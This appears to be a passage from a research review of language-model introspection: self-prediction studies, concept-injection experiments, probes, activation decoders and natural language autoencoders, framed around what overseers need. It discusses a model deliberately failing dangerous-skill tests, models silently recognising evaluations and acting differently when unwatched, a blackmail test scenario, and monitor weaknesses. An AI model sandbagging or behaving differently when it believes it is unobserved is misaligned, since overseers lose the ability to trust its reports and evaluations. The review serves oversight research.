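| Binder and colleagues | Whether a challenge changes the answer | Description of the situation | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o | None (74.5% against 76.5%) |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint | Question with hint | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Advantage for Qwen (83.4% against 58.1%) |
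| Zeng and colleagues | How often an edit changes the answer | Original and edited prompts | Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-OSS-20B | None consistently with Llama; some with GPT-OSS |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes a behaviour | Conversation, including the response | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | None in either direction |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Whether the assistant misbehaved | Conversation, including the response | Qwen3.6-27B, two outside models | Advantage (AUROC 0.907 against 0.684 and 0.647) |
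| Song and colleagues | Preference between sentences or words | The two options | 21 open models, untrained | None beyond similarity |
| Mayne and colleagues | Answers to similar cases, from an explanation | Original answer and explanation | Five model families, untrained | Advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Whether an answer will be correct | Activations on the question | Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | Small, on disputed factual questions only |

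### Why the results differ

General capability explains part of the pattern, but not the original result, where each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. When one predictor is much better than the other, the difference in capability can hide a real advantage in predicting oneself. Suppose Qwen is 10 points better than Llama at this kind of task, and predicting oneself adds 4 points. Qwen will then beat Llama by 14 points on Qwen's behaviour and by 6 points on Llama's. The models' margins on their own behaviour are therefore +14 and −6, which average to the 4-point bonus. So Qwen's win over Llama in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues does not by itself rule out privileged access. Capability doesn't explain the result of Karvonen and colleagues so easily, because neither model won on the other's behaviour there.

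The type of question probably matters too. A model can have an advantage only where its behaviour differs from what an outsider would expect. Ashuach and colleagues found direct evidence of this for factual questions. Extending it to other questions is conjecture, but it would explain why Llama had an advantage in predicting the second letter of an animal it would name, but not in predicting whether it would give in to a challenge. The letter depends on an arbitrary choice among many animals. Whether a model gives in may depend mostly on how hard the question is, which another model can judge just as well.

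The way Karvonen and colleagues selected test cases may have had a similar effect. They removed behaviours with vague or unstable causes, which are hard for an outsider to predict from the text. These are also the cases where private information would help most, though it is unknown whether either model could have used it.

Karvonen and colleagues were unsure why Li and colleagues found a large advantage with the same two models. They suggested that the effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had also found no advantage when hints were involved. Alternatively, a model may have to learn the target's general habits before it can benefit from private information. Those habits are quick to learn with one kind of hint, but 23,944 examples may not be enough when there are thousands of different behaviours, so an advantage might appear only with more data.

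Another possible explanation is that some predictors look back at a finished answer while others forecast one. A model forecasting its own next word can begin the computation that would produce it, which an outsider can't do. Once the answer is written, the outsider can read it, so the model loses much of its advantage. This fits the contrast between the original test and the one by Karvonen and colleagues, but it too is conjecture, because these studies also differ in their questions, models and data.

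Zeng and colleagues asked models to forecast their own behaviour and found no consistent advantage over other models. The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* judged finished conversations and beat the outside models by a wide margin. That margin may exaggerate the value of private information, because the outside models may have been poor monitors for other reasons. They also scored well below an external monitor that had no such training, which scored 0.828.

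Similarity is the best-supported explanation for why an advantage appears at all, although it can't explain why the same pair of models shows an advantage on one task but not another. Besides the evidence from Song and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, a slightly older close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described Llama-3.1-8B's internal features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. Lindsey proposes a way to reconcile the two sides: models do predict themselves better than other models do, because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but this doesn't require explicit awareness of how it is processing a question. On this view, a model predicts itself well much as a person can guess what their identical twin would find funny by noticing what they find funny themselves.

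If the advantage comes mainly from similarity, an overseer may not need to rely on a suspect model's own account of its behaviour. A closely related model, trained on examples of that behaviour, might predict it almost as well.

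## What would count as genuine self-report?

A model can show that its self-reports are genuine by predicting its own behaviour better than other models can. Researchers have proposed other standards, and the same report can pass one and fail another. The choice of standard matters to an overseer because a report may be accurate for a reason that stops holding in a new situation.

### Three definitions

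Binder and colleagues define introspection by where the information comes from. As worded in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online summary of their work, the definition excludes facts that follow, logically or inductively, from a model's training data. Taken literally, this rules out almost everything, since the training data and procedure largely determine the weights, and the weights determine what the model does. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* raises the opposite worry, that a model could meet the definition by a method very unlike what people ordinarily mean by introspection.

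In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They reject a model's account of how it wrote a creative piece as introspective, but accept a model's correct inference about its own sampling temperature.

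Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider that too generous. They count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than a third party without special knowledge could get with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be perfectly reliable. For example, a model's report about its activations would qualify if an outsider would need more computation to find the same information.

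### Reading one's own temperature

The temperature example shows how the last two definitions differ. A model writes a short sentence about elephants, then says whether its sampling temperature was high or low. The temperature affects the sentence and the sentence affects the answer, so a correct answer meets Comşa and Shanahan's definition. But anyone else could infer the same thing from the sentence. Song and colleagues compare this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, and their temperature caused the report, but they found out in the same way as anyone else in the room.

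The model has no better source than the text, because the temperature affects only how the software picks from the network's finished probabilities.

In their first study, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models write factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In the second study, the models judged the temperature behind their own sentences and other models' sentences. They did no better on their own sentences than on others', and no better than guessing on either. Comşa and Shanahan's definition also requires accuracy, so these four models would rarely satisfy it either. The original example, however, used older Gemini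 models that were no longer available.

A blog post by Kind describes how the inference can fail even in a model that is good at it. Someone sets a high temperature but fills in the model's answer in advance with a dull, factual sentence about elephants. The model takes the sentence for its own and draws the wrong conclusion about the temperature. People don't normally make this kind of mistake about their own states, since someone with a headache knows that it is their own.

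### Planting a thought

Researchers can exclude the text as a source by changing a model's activations while leaving its input alone. Lindsey's experiments, which produced the example about loudness and shouting, do this. Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state is correct.
- **Grounding.** The description would change if the state changed.
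- **Internality.** The model does not work out the state by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers the fact that it is in the state, and does not merely act on it.

The last criterion rules out a model that says "I am thinking about love" only because something in its activations pushed it towards the word "love". Lindsey's experiments test this criterion only indirectly. They ask the model whether it notices an injected thought at all, and a push towards a particular word wouldn't produce the answer "yes".

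For the systematic tests, Lindsey made each concept vector v from the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about" a word, minus their average for other words, and added it to the activations h at one layer with strength α:

h ← h + αv

Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher might inject thoughts. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept.

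Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If the injection was too weak, the model did not detect it, and if it was too strong, the concept dominated its answer. After a strong injection of "dust", the model reported a faint speck of dust. Sometimes the concept influenced the answer without the model detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model in one answer denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

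The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a stricter version on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question. They had fixed the words of that exchange in advance, so the model could detect the injection only through its stored record of the earlier activations, which it uses when processing later text.

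When the researchers simply asked about an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% if there was one and 0.2% if there wasn't. They then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, and the probabilities rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. Even then, "no" was the more likely answer on average.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also discuss work by Macar and colleagues, who raised the detection rate in Gemma 3 27B by removing activation directions associated with refusal. The rates in the table are not strictly comparable, because Lindsey required the model to name the concept, while the Qwen figures are probabilities of a single word.

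| Model and conditions | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best layer and strength | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, question only | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal directions removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs that Qwen carried more information than it reported. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer, to see which word is most likely at that layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. They suggest that training on human feedback may have taught the model to deny such abilities, but they did not test this.

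### What else could produce a "yes"?

An injection can make a model more likely to say yes to any question, as it does in Llama-3.1-8B. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) tried 40 combinations of layer and strength, and compared the question about injected thoughts with unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection shifted the model towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on both kinds of question (correlation 0.999). Lindsey ran a similar check on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no such increase.

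The check on Qwen gave less clear results. Injection barely changed its answers to questions with an obvious answer, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection shifted the answers by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several of the prompts, this shift was larger than the shift in its answers about introspection.

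Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that a model could pass these checks without introspecting. They say a convincing test must require privileged access, so that nobody could solve it using cues in the input. It must also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own state instead of merely being affected by it. Lindsey's "ocean" example shows the difference, because the concept shaped what the model wrote even though the model denied noticing anything. Good scores cannot establish second-order computation unless a model that represents its own state would score differently from one that is merely affected by it.

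Singh and colleagues used the first condition to re-examine an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden activations. They built simple classifiers that saw only the numerical codes of the names in each question, before the network had processed them in context. These classifiers matched or beat the models, so the labels may mostly have reflected something as simple as how common a name is. When Singh and colleagues removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the input, the models' performance fell to baseline.

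Injection experiments meet the first condition because the input stays the same. To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials where they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. When the models could answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms. But they also reported injected thoughts when the only manipulation was in the prompt.

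The researchers then let the models choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no intervention. Llama performed near chance and chose altered activations too often, while Qwen3-32B strongly preferred to report no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is odd, regardless of the source.

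### How strong is the case after a year of replications?

In *LLM Introspection*, published in December by the AI welfare research organisation Eleos AI, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of injection experiments, repeated existing set-ups on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller describes the results as fairly messy, and concludes that these explanations can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The most plausible candidates for the ability are models whose activations only their developers can access, so Shiller says it is up to those developers to show that their models are different.

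Defenders of the ability can answer some of this, because a model could notice a thought without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could represent the content of its states accurately with no idea where it came from. In one of Lindsey's experiments, all the models performed well above chance both at naming a word injected during an unrelated sentence and at copying out that sentence. They could therefore tell the injected concept apart from the text they were given, though this is easier than telling whether an instruction or an injection had made a concept prominent.

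Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on Kind's objection about swapped text. When Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's answer, the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The words in the conversation were the same both times, so the model must have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word.

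A detector of general oddity also couldn't identify which concept someone had injected. Qwen could pick the concept from a list of nine, though unevenly. Under the best prompt it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a maximum of log₂ 9, or 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss that work, accept the point and do not claim second-order monitoring.

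Their results also depend heavily on wording, in ways that neither side explains well. Asking Qwen whether some concept "seems particularly salient" gave 68% to 84% accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection. Guessing would give 50%. Asking with an accurate description of the injection gave 42% to 70%. The document on introspection helped Qwen but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

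*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed attempt to reproduce Lindsey's result on one of the largest open models. Its author suspects that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training rather than from size. Lindsey's comparison is consistent with post-training playing a role, because model versions with only the initial training on text did no better on injection trials than their false alarms would explain. The failure on Llama doesn't refute the result on Claude, but that result remains difficult for anyone outside Anthropic to examine.

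Evidence that doesn't depend on asking models about their states is more favourable. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tested models' behaviour instead, and their token probabilities suggested an internal signal that they could use to judge their own knowledge. Their metacognitive abilities were coarse, however, and varied with context.

### Does training help the case?

If models can't yet report their internal states reliably, developers could train them to. Hahami and colleagues tried this with a method they call Introspection Fine-Tuning. They gave a model ten numbered sentences, injected a concept vector into the activations for one of them, and asked which sentence it was. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to give the correct number. Asking the model to choose a sentence avoids the bias towards answering "yes", and random guessing would be right 10% of the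 time.

The smallest model, Llama-1B, improved its score from 9.6% to 60.6%, averaged over many injection layers and strengths. The 3-billion-parameter version improved from 14.4% to 34.7%, and the 8-billion one from 16.8% to 28.3%. Both larger models had already scored 100% at their best setting before training, so training mainly widened the range of injections they could locate. The choice of training injections also mattered. Llama-1B reached only 28.2% when every training injection was at the same layer, and 14.9% when the vectors were random noise instead of concepts.

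Hahami and colleagues also report transfer to a new task, in which the model had to identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Llama-1B's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing gives 50%, so the model went from well below chance to roughly chance. At its best setting it reached 100%, compared with 49.9% before training, which suggests some transfer under favourable conditions but is far from a general ability to read its own states.

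Locating a perturbed sentence may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to find the perturbed sentence from the activations of OLMo 3 32B. With nine sentences, chance is 11.1%. Early in the model's initial training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. After the rest of that stage and some further training on text, but before any training as an assistant, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

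At the same setting, a probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained network with random weights. The injection therefore leaves a trace that spreads to later tokens even without training. Rubin and colleagues infer that a model could learn to report this trace without gaining wider access to its own computation, although they did not establish that the model's answers use what the probe finds. Test results can also depend heavily on the settings. The same model scored 89.6% when they injected at the first layer and 37.7% at layer 6.

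Training can also teach a model to report something that merely correlates with the right answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer a factual question correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains it tracked their consistency, meaning how far their possible answers concentrated on one option. The models learned to track consistency early and accuracy later. Consistent answers are usually accurate, but when a model is consistently wrong, its confidence can be high on the errors that an overseer would most want it to flag.

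These reports may be introspective in Comşa and Shanahan's sense even though they describe the wrong property, because consistency is still a fact about the model. Testing accuracy on familiar questions could not reveal this error.

Whether training strengthens the evidence depends on what the model could have learned from it. If a model was trained on recorded behaviour, a high score is weak evidence of introspection unless the model also beats other models trained on the same records. This is less of a problem with planted states, because the text is the same wherever the state is injected, so a model that locates the injection must be using its activations. Rubin and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which training on interventions made models rely less on correlated signals and more on the signal they were supposed to report.

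Even that does not settle whether Singh and colleagues' second condition is met. They expect developers could train a model to tell an injection from an altered prompt, but the model might succeed by learning what injections typically look like. Stronger evidence would come from testing it on kinds of state absent from training, or from tracing the mechanism, as Guo and colleagues began to do by copying activations between runs.

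### What an overseer needs

Much oversight requires only a reliable forecast. Suppose a company wants to know which customer requests its model will mishandle, so it can send those requests to a person. It can compare forecasts with what happens and use the most accurate forecaster, whether that is the model itself, a related model or a statistical rule.

A forecast is not enough when different internal states lead to the same visible behaviour. A model that fails a test of dangerous skills may lack the skills or may be failing on purpose, and a forecast that it will fail the next test is correct either way. To tell the two apart, an overseer needs a report that would change if the internal state were different. The same applies when a model behaves well and the overseer needs to know whether it would still do so if it believed nobody was checking.

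For this purpose, grounding matters more than whether the report involves a second-order representation. Researchers can test grounding by changing the model's state but not the text, which should change the report, or by changing the text but not the state, which should not. Injection experiments are the first kind of test. Singh and colleagues' altered prompts are closer to the second, although telling a model to obsess over a concept probably changes its activations too.

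The error rates also have to suit the job. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 conversations contain the state an overseer is looking for. At Qwen's rates with the document, the model would flag about 4 of those 10 and about 8 of the other 990, so two-thirds of its warnings would be false and it would miss most of the real cases. Claude raised no false alarms in 100 trials, but that is too few trials to rule out a true rate as high as about 3%, which would mean about 30 false warnings in this example.

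An overseer with access to the activations may not need the model's report. Rubin and colleagues' probe located injections more accurately than the model did and used little computation, so the model's answers on that task would probably not meet Song and colleagues' standard if the outsider can read activations. But the probe needed labelled examples and could give only the nine answers its designers had chosen, while Claude named injected concepts without a list to choose from. A self-report is most valuable to an overseer who doesn't yet know which state to look for, and Lindsey's best result under those conditions was about 20% success on planted single words.

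## Can models be trained to describe their internal computations?

Models can learn to describe some of what happens inside them. On one task, their descriptions fit the activations slightly better than the training labels did. It is less clear that the descriptions have to come from the model itself, because other programs can read the same activations.

Researchers can't get correct descriptions of a model's internal computations by running it, so they need another source. Some use existing interpretability tools, and others give a model known internal quantities and ask it to report them.

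### Labels from interpretability tools

Li and colleagues fine-tuned an explainer model to answer questions q about a target model M. An interpretability tool T supplied the correct explanation T(M, q), and training minimised this loss:

L = −E[log p(T(M, q) | q)]

Training a model to describe its internal computations is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that an interpretability tool supplies the target answers instead of a person. Li and colleagues used this method for three tasks: describing what features encode, predicting the effects of activation patching, and predicting the effects of removing part of the input.

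A feature is a direction in the activations that ideally stands for one recognisable thing. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. If a feature is strongly active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". Li and colleagues took about 131,000 features per layer of Llama-3.1-8B from a published dictionary. They took the descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database where language models had labelled each feature from text that activated it.

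During training, the researchers inserted a feature's vector into the explainer's input where a word would normally go. This lets the explainer take any vector, including kinds it never saw in training. They tested it on new features, full activations, and the difference between the activations from two similar sentences.

A separate model, called a simulator, reads the description and predicts how active the vector will be on each token of a text. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100.

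| Source of the description of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Trained Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-70B, vectors aligned first | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
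| Label of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Neuronpedia's own label | 43.3 | – | – |

Training helped Llama on all three kinds of vector, although the gain on full activations was modest because the untrained model already scored 43.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B described the 8-billion-parameter model less well than that model described itself, and on full activations it did far worse than looking up the most similar labelled feature.

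Much of the larger model's difficulty was with the format of the vectors. Its activation vectors differ in length from the smaller model's, so it received the smaller model's vectors through a linear map that it had to learn. When the researchers trained this map in advance to line up the two models' activations, the score on full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. The own-model advantage on this task may therefore mostly reflect familiarity with the format. That would explain why the close relative Llama-3-8B, whose activations are very similar, does as well as the target.

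General ability can also matter more than being the same model as the target. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, a judge compared descriptions with the original labels. The trained Gemma-2-9B scored 43%, while Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a version with extra training to follow instructions, scored 57%.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

The second task used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The target model completed "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from a list of countries. The researchers then copied in an activation from the same model's run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

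Qwen3-8B trained on its own results got both parts right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on Qwen's results. Llama scored 48.6% on itself, and Qwen scored 41.7% on Llama. On average, a model scored about 8 points higher on itself than the other model did on it. Without training, each model scored 5% or less on itself.

These scores overstate how well the models read activations. When Li and colleagues left the copied activation out of the question, Qwen's score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9% and Llama's from 48.6% to 45.2%. Most of the accuracy came from the text, the layer and the position of the patched token. In Llama's training data, for example, patching the last token of the city's name in the first eight layers changed the answer in 1,101 of 1,203 cases, while patching it in the last eight did so in 64 of 178. A model could learn such patterns as general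 facts about where the network holds information.

The third task was the question about removing a hint, on which Qwen had a large own-model advantage. Training helped Llama much less, and its predictions of the answer it would give without the hint stayed at chance.

In all three tasks, Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed and trained a copy of it to be the explainer, so the trained Llama describes the original Llama and not itself. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but consider it more useful to explain a model that already exists. Keeping the target fixed also stops the labels from going out of date. But the explainer is a separate model that started with the target's weights, and the experiments do not show whether its descriptions would track changes in its own computations.

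### Hidden decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, built the answer key into the model. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, is choosing a flat. Each decision involves five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and each attribute has a random weight w between −100 and 100. The character chooses the option with the higher total, where x is the option's normalised value on an attribute:

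score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40, and the two flats differ only in those attributes. The first flat has values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height, so it scores 72 − 32 = 40. The second is darker and has a lower ceiling, with values of 0.5 and 0.1, so it scores 40 − 4 = 36. Macbeth therefore chooses the first.

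The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained those choices. These estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the models had largely learned to choose as the characters would.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The table compares its answers with the weights estimated from its choices.

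| Weights and stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights, original model's guesses | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Hidden weights, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hidden weights, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Using known random weights lets researchers check whether a model accurately describes how it makes decisions. The model can't guess the weights from common sense, since Macbeth, for example, is as likely to be assigned a preference for low ceilings as for high ones. It can't repeat them from memory, because the numbers don't appear in the first round of training, and it can't infer them from its earlier choices, because those are in other conversations. Researchers can also confirm from the model's behaviour that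 it uses the weights, which they can't do with an ordinary explanation of a decision.

The researchers trained the models to report their weights by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results. The models therefore learned something more general than a list of numbers. For comparison, the best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own decision weights is about 0.80.

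The results on ordinary preferences are the most relevant to oversight, because developers don't plant most of the preferences they would like to know about. In these tests, the models chose for new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, using whatever preferences they already attributed to those characters. But any capable model might guess these preferences, which it could not do with random weights, and the study did not test whether another model could report them equally well. Some of the gain could also come from learning how to express a preference on the researchers' scale.

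Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Fine-tuning a model to choose in a certain way may also dispose it to describe itself that way, without it inspecting its own workings. The attribute weights summarise many choices, and nobody located them in the activations. The study therefore shows that models can report quantitatively what drives their decisions, but it provides little evidence about how the network carries out those decisions.

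A decision weight may be easier to report than the behavioural rates that Blandfort and Pawar studied, because a model has to use something like it every time it makes a choice. This is conjecture, since neither study looked for these quantities inside the network.

### Forecasts from a probe

An overseer who can read a model's activations can get the same information in other ways. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on the activations that a model computes while reading its input. Despite the title, it is the probes rather than the model that predict what the whole output will be like, before the model writes its first token.

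The probes predicted whether a prompt would get past the model's safety training, whether the model would fail to follow instructions, and how confident it would be. An early warning system built on the probes reduced successful jailbreaks by 91%. On text classification tasks where the model normally reasons first, the probes could often supply the final answer early, which reduced the computation needed to run the model by an average of 65% across 27 datasets with almost no loss of accuracy.

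Ashok and May used conformal prediction to put provable limits on the probes' errors. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to decide how confident a forecast must be before anyone acts on it. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones, so it is less reliable for rare misconduct or an attacker who keeps changing tactics.

Self-prediction training failed on most longer outputs, so a probe that forecasts properties of an entire response has a clear advantage there. However, it forecasts only the properties its designers trained it on. A probe for jailbreaks can predict that a prompt will succeed, but it can't show why or detect a different problem.

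### Decoders that answer questions

Activation decoders remove that restriction, because an overseer can ask them any question. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained decoders on question-and-answer data, classification tasks, and a task of predicting the text around an activation. Adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the results.

In one demonstration, the target model had learned a game of giving hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The decoder reported both the model's goal and the word. Transluce's *Research* page lists an August 2026 report on scaling these decoders to trillion-parameter models.

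A decoder can answer correctly without finding anything beyond the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which a decoder reconstructs the nearby text from an activation and then answers from that text. An overseer who already has the transcript would learn nothing from such an answer. The secret-word game partly avoids this problem because the word never appears in the target's output.

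Decoders also make things up. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that their own question-answering decoders did so confidently. When asked about a case in which a model had deliberately withheld help with bypassing electronic locks, one decoder produced an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could raise or lower a decoder's scores by 10%. A decoder can also build a plausible answer from the question alone, for example when asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian.

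The answers normally come with no indication of how reliable they are. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared five ways of estimating a decoder's confidence on the secret-word task. If an auditor can list the possible words, the best method is to have the decoder score each one. Otherwise, the best method is to sample 20 free-text answers and see how often they agree. This method needed only five known secret words for tuning, but long accounts of a model's motives are harder to compare than single words.

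### Describing an activation without a question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, also developed natural language autoencoders, which don't need a question or a labelled answer. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text description z. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the squared error:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

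R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0.7 means using the description cut that guessing error by 70%. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This loss does not require z to be readable, and in some early runs z became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

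The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They referred to Russian long before the reply, and similar early signs appeared for other languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

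The researchers also tested some descriptions by intervention. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. At sufficient strength, this replaced the rabbit ending, usually with "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time. The intervention provides evidence that the plan affected the output, which a plausible description alone would not provide.

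But the descriptions contain many false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as training continued, even though reconstruction improved.

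These checks cover only claims about the text, which can be compared with the original. Overseers mostly want claims about what the model is thinking, which can't be checked this way. For instance, descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised a test without saying so. Signs of test awareness appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers changed the activations or made the tests more realistic. This supports using the rate to compare conditions, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. In a blackmail scenario, the method detected less awareness than the model stated openly, partly because it examined only 50 tokens from each long response.

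### Errors in the labels

Labels from interpretability tools may be wrong, and a model trained on them can learn the mistakes. Labels made by sampling a model's behaviour avoid this problem because they record what the model did. Among interpretability labels, the risk is greatest for feature descriptions and smaller for the results of patching experiments, which record what happened when someone intervened.

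Li and colleagues examined 100 of their explainer's descriptions that received the lowest score for similarity to the original label. Poor labels accounted for 43.5% of these cases, while only about 27% were clear failures by the explainer. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its label referred to technical terms from computing. The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts.

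A model can improve on its teacher in this way when the teacher's errors are scattered, because training on many examples favours the pattern the examples share. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the labelling tool always described features for deception as features for fiction, the explainer would learn to do the same and get a perfect score for it. Examining low-scoring descriptions wouldn't reveal such errors, because the description and the label would agree.

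The simulator is a more independent check because it compares descriptions with real activations. The explainer's descriptions scored 45.1 on it, compared with 43.3 for the original labels. But Li and colleagues trained the simulator using Neuronpedia labels, so it may share some of the labels' faults.

Other methods try to avoid depending on labels. *Predictive Concept Decoders* trains its interpretability assistant to predict the target model's behaviour, which researchers can measure directly. Natural language autoencoders score a description by how closely the reconstructor can recover the original activation from it, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this score doesn't check whether the description's claims are true. A false claim can raise the score if it helps the reconstructor. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual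 claims, removing true ones hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

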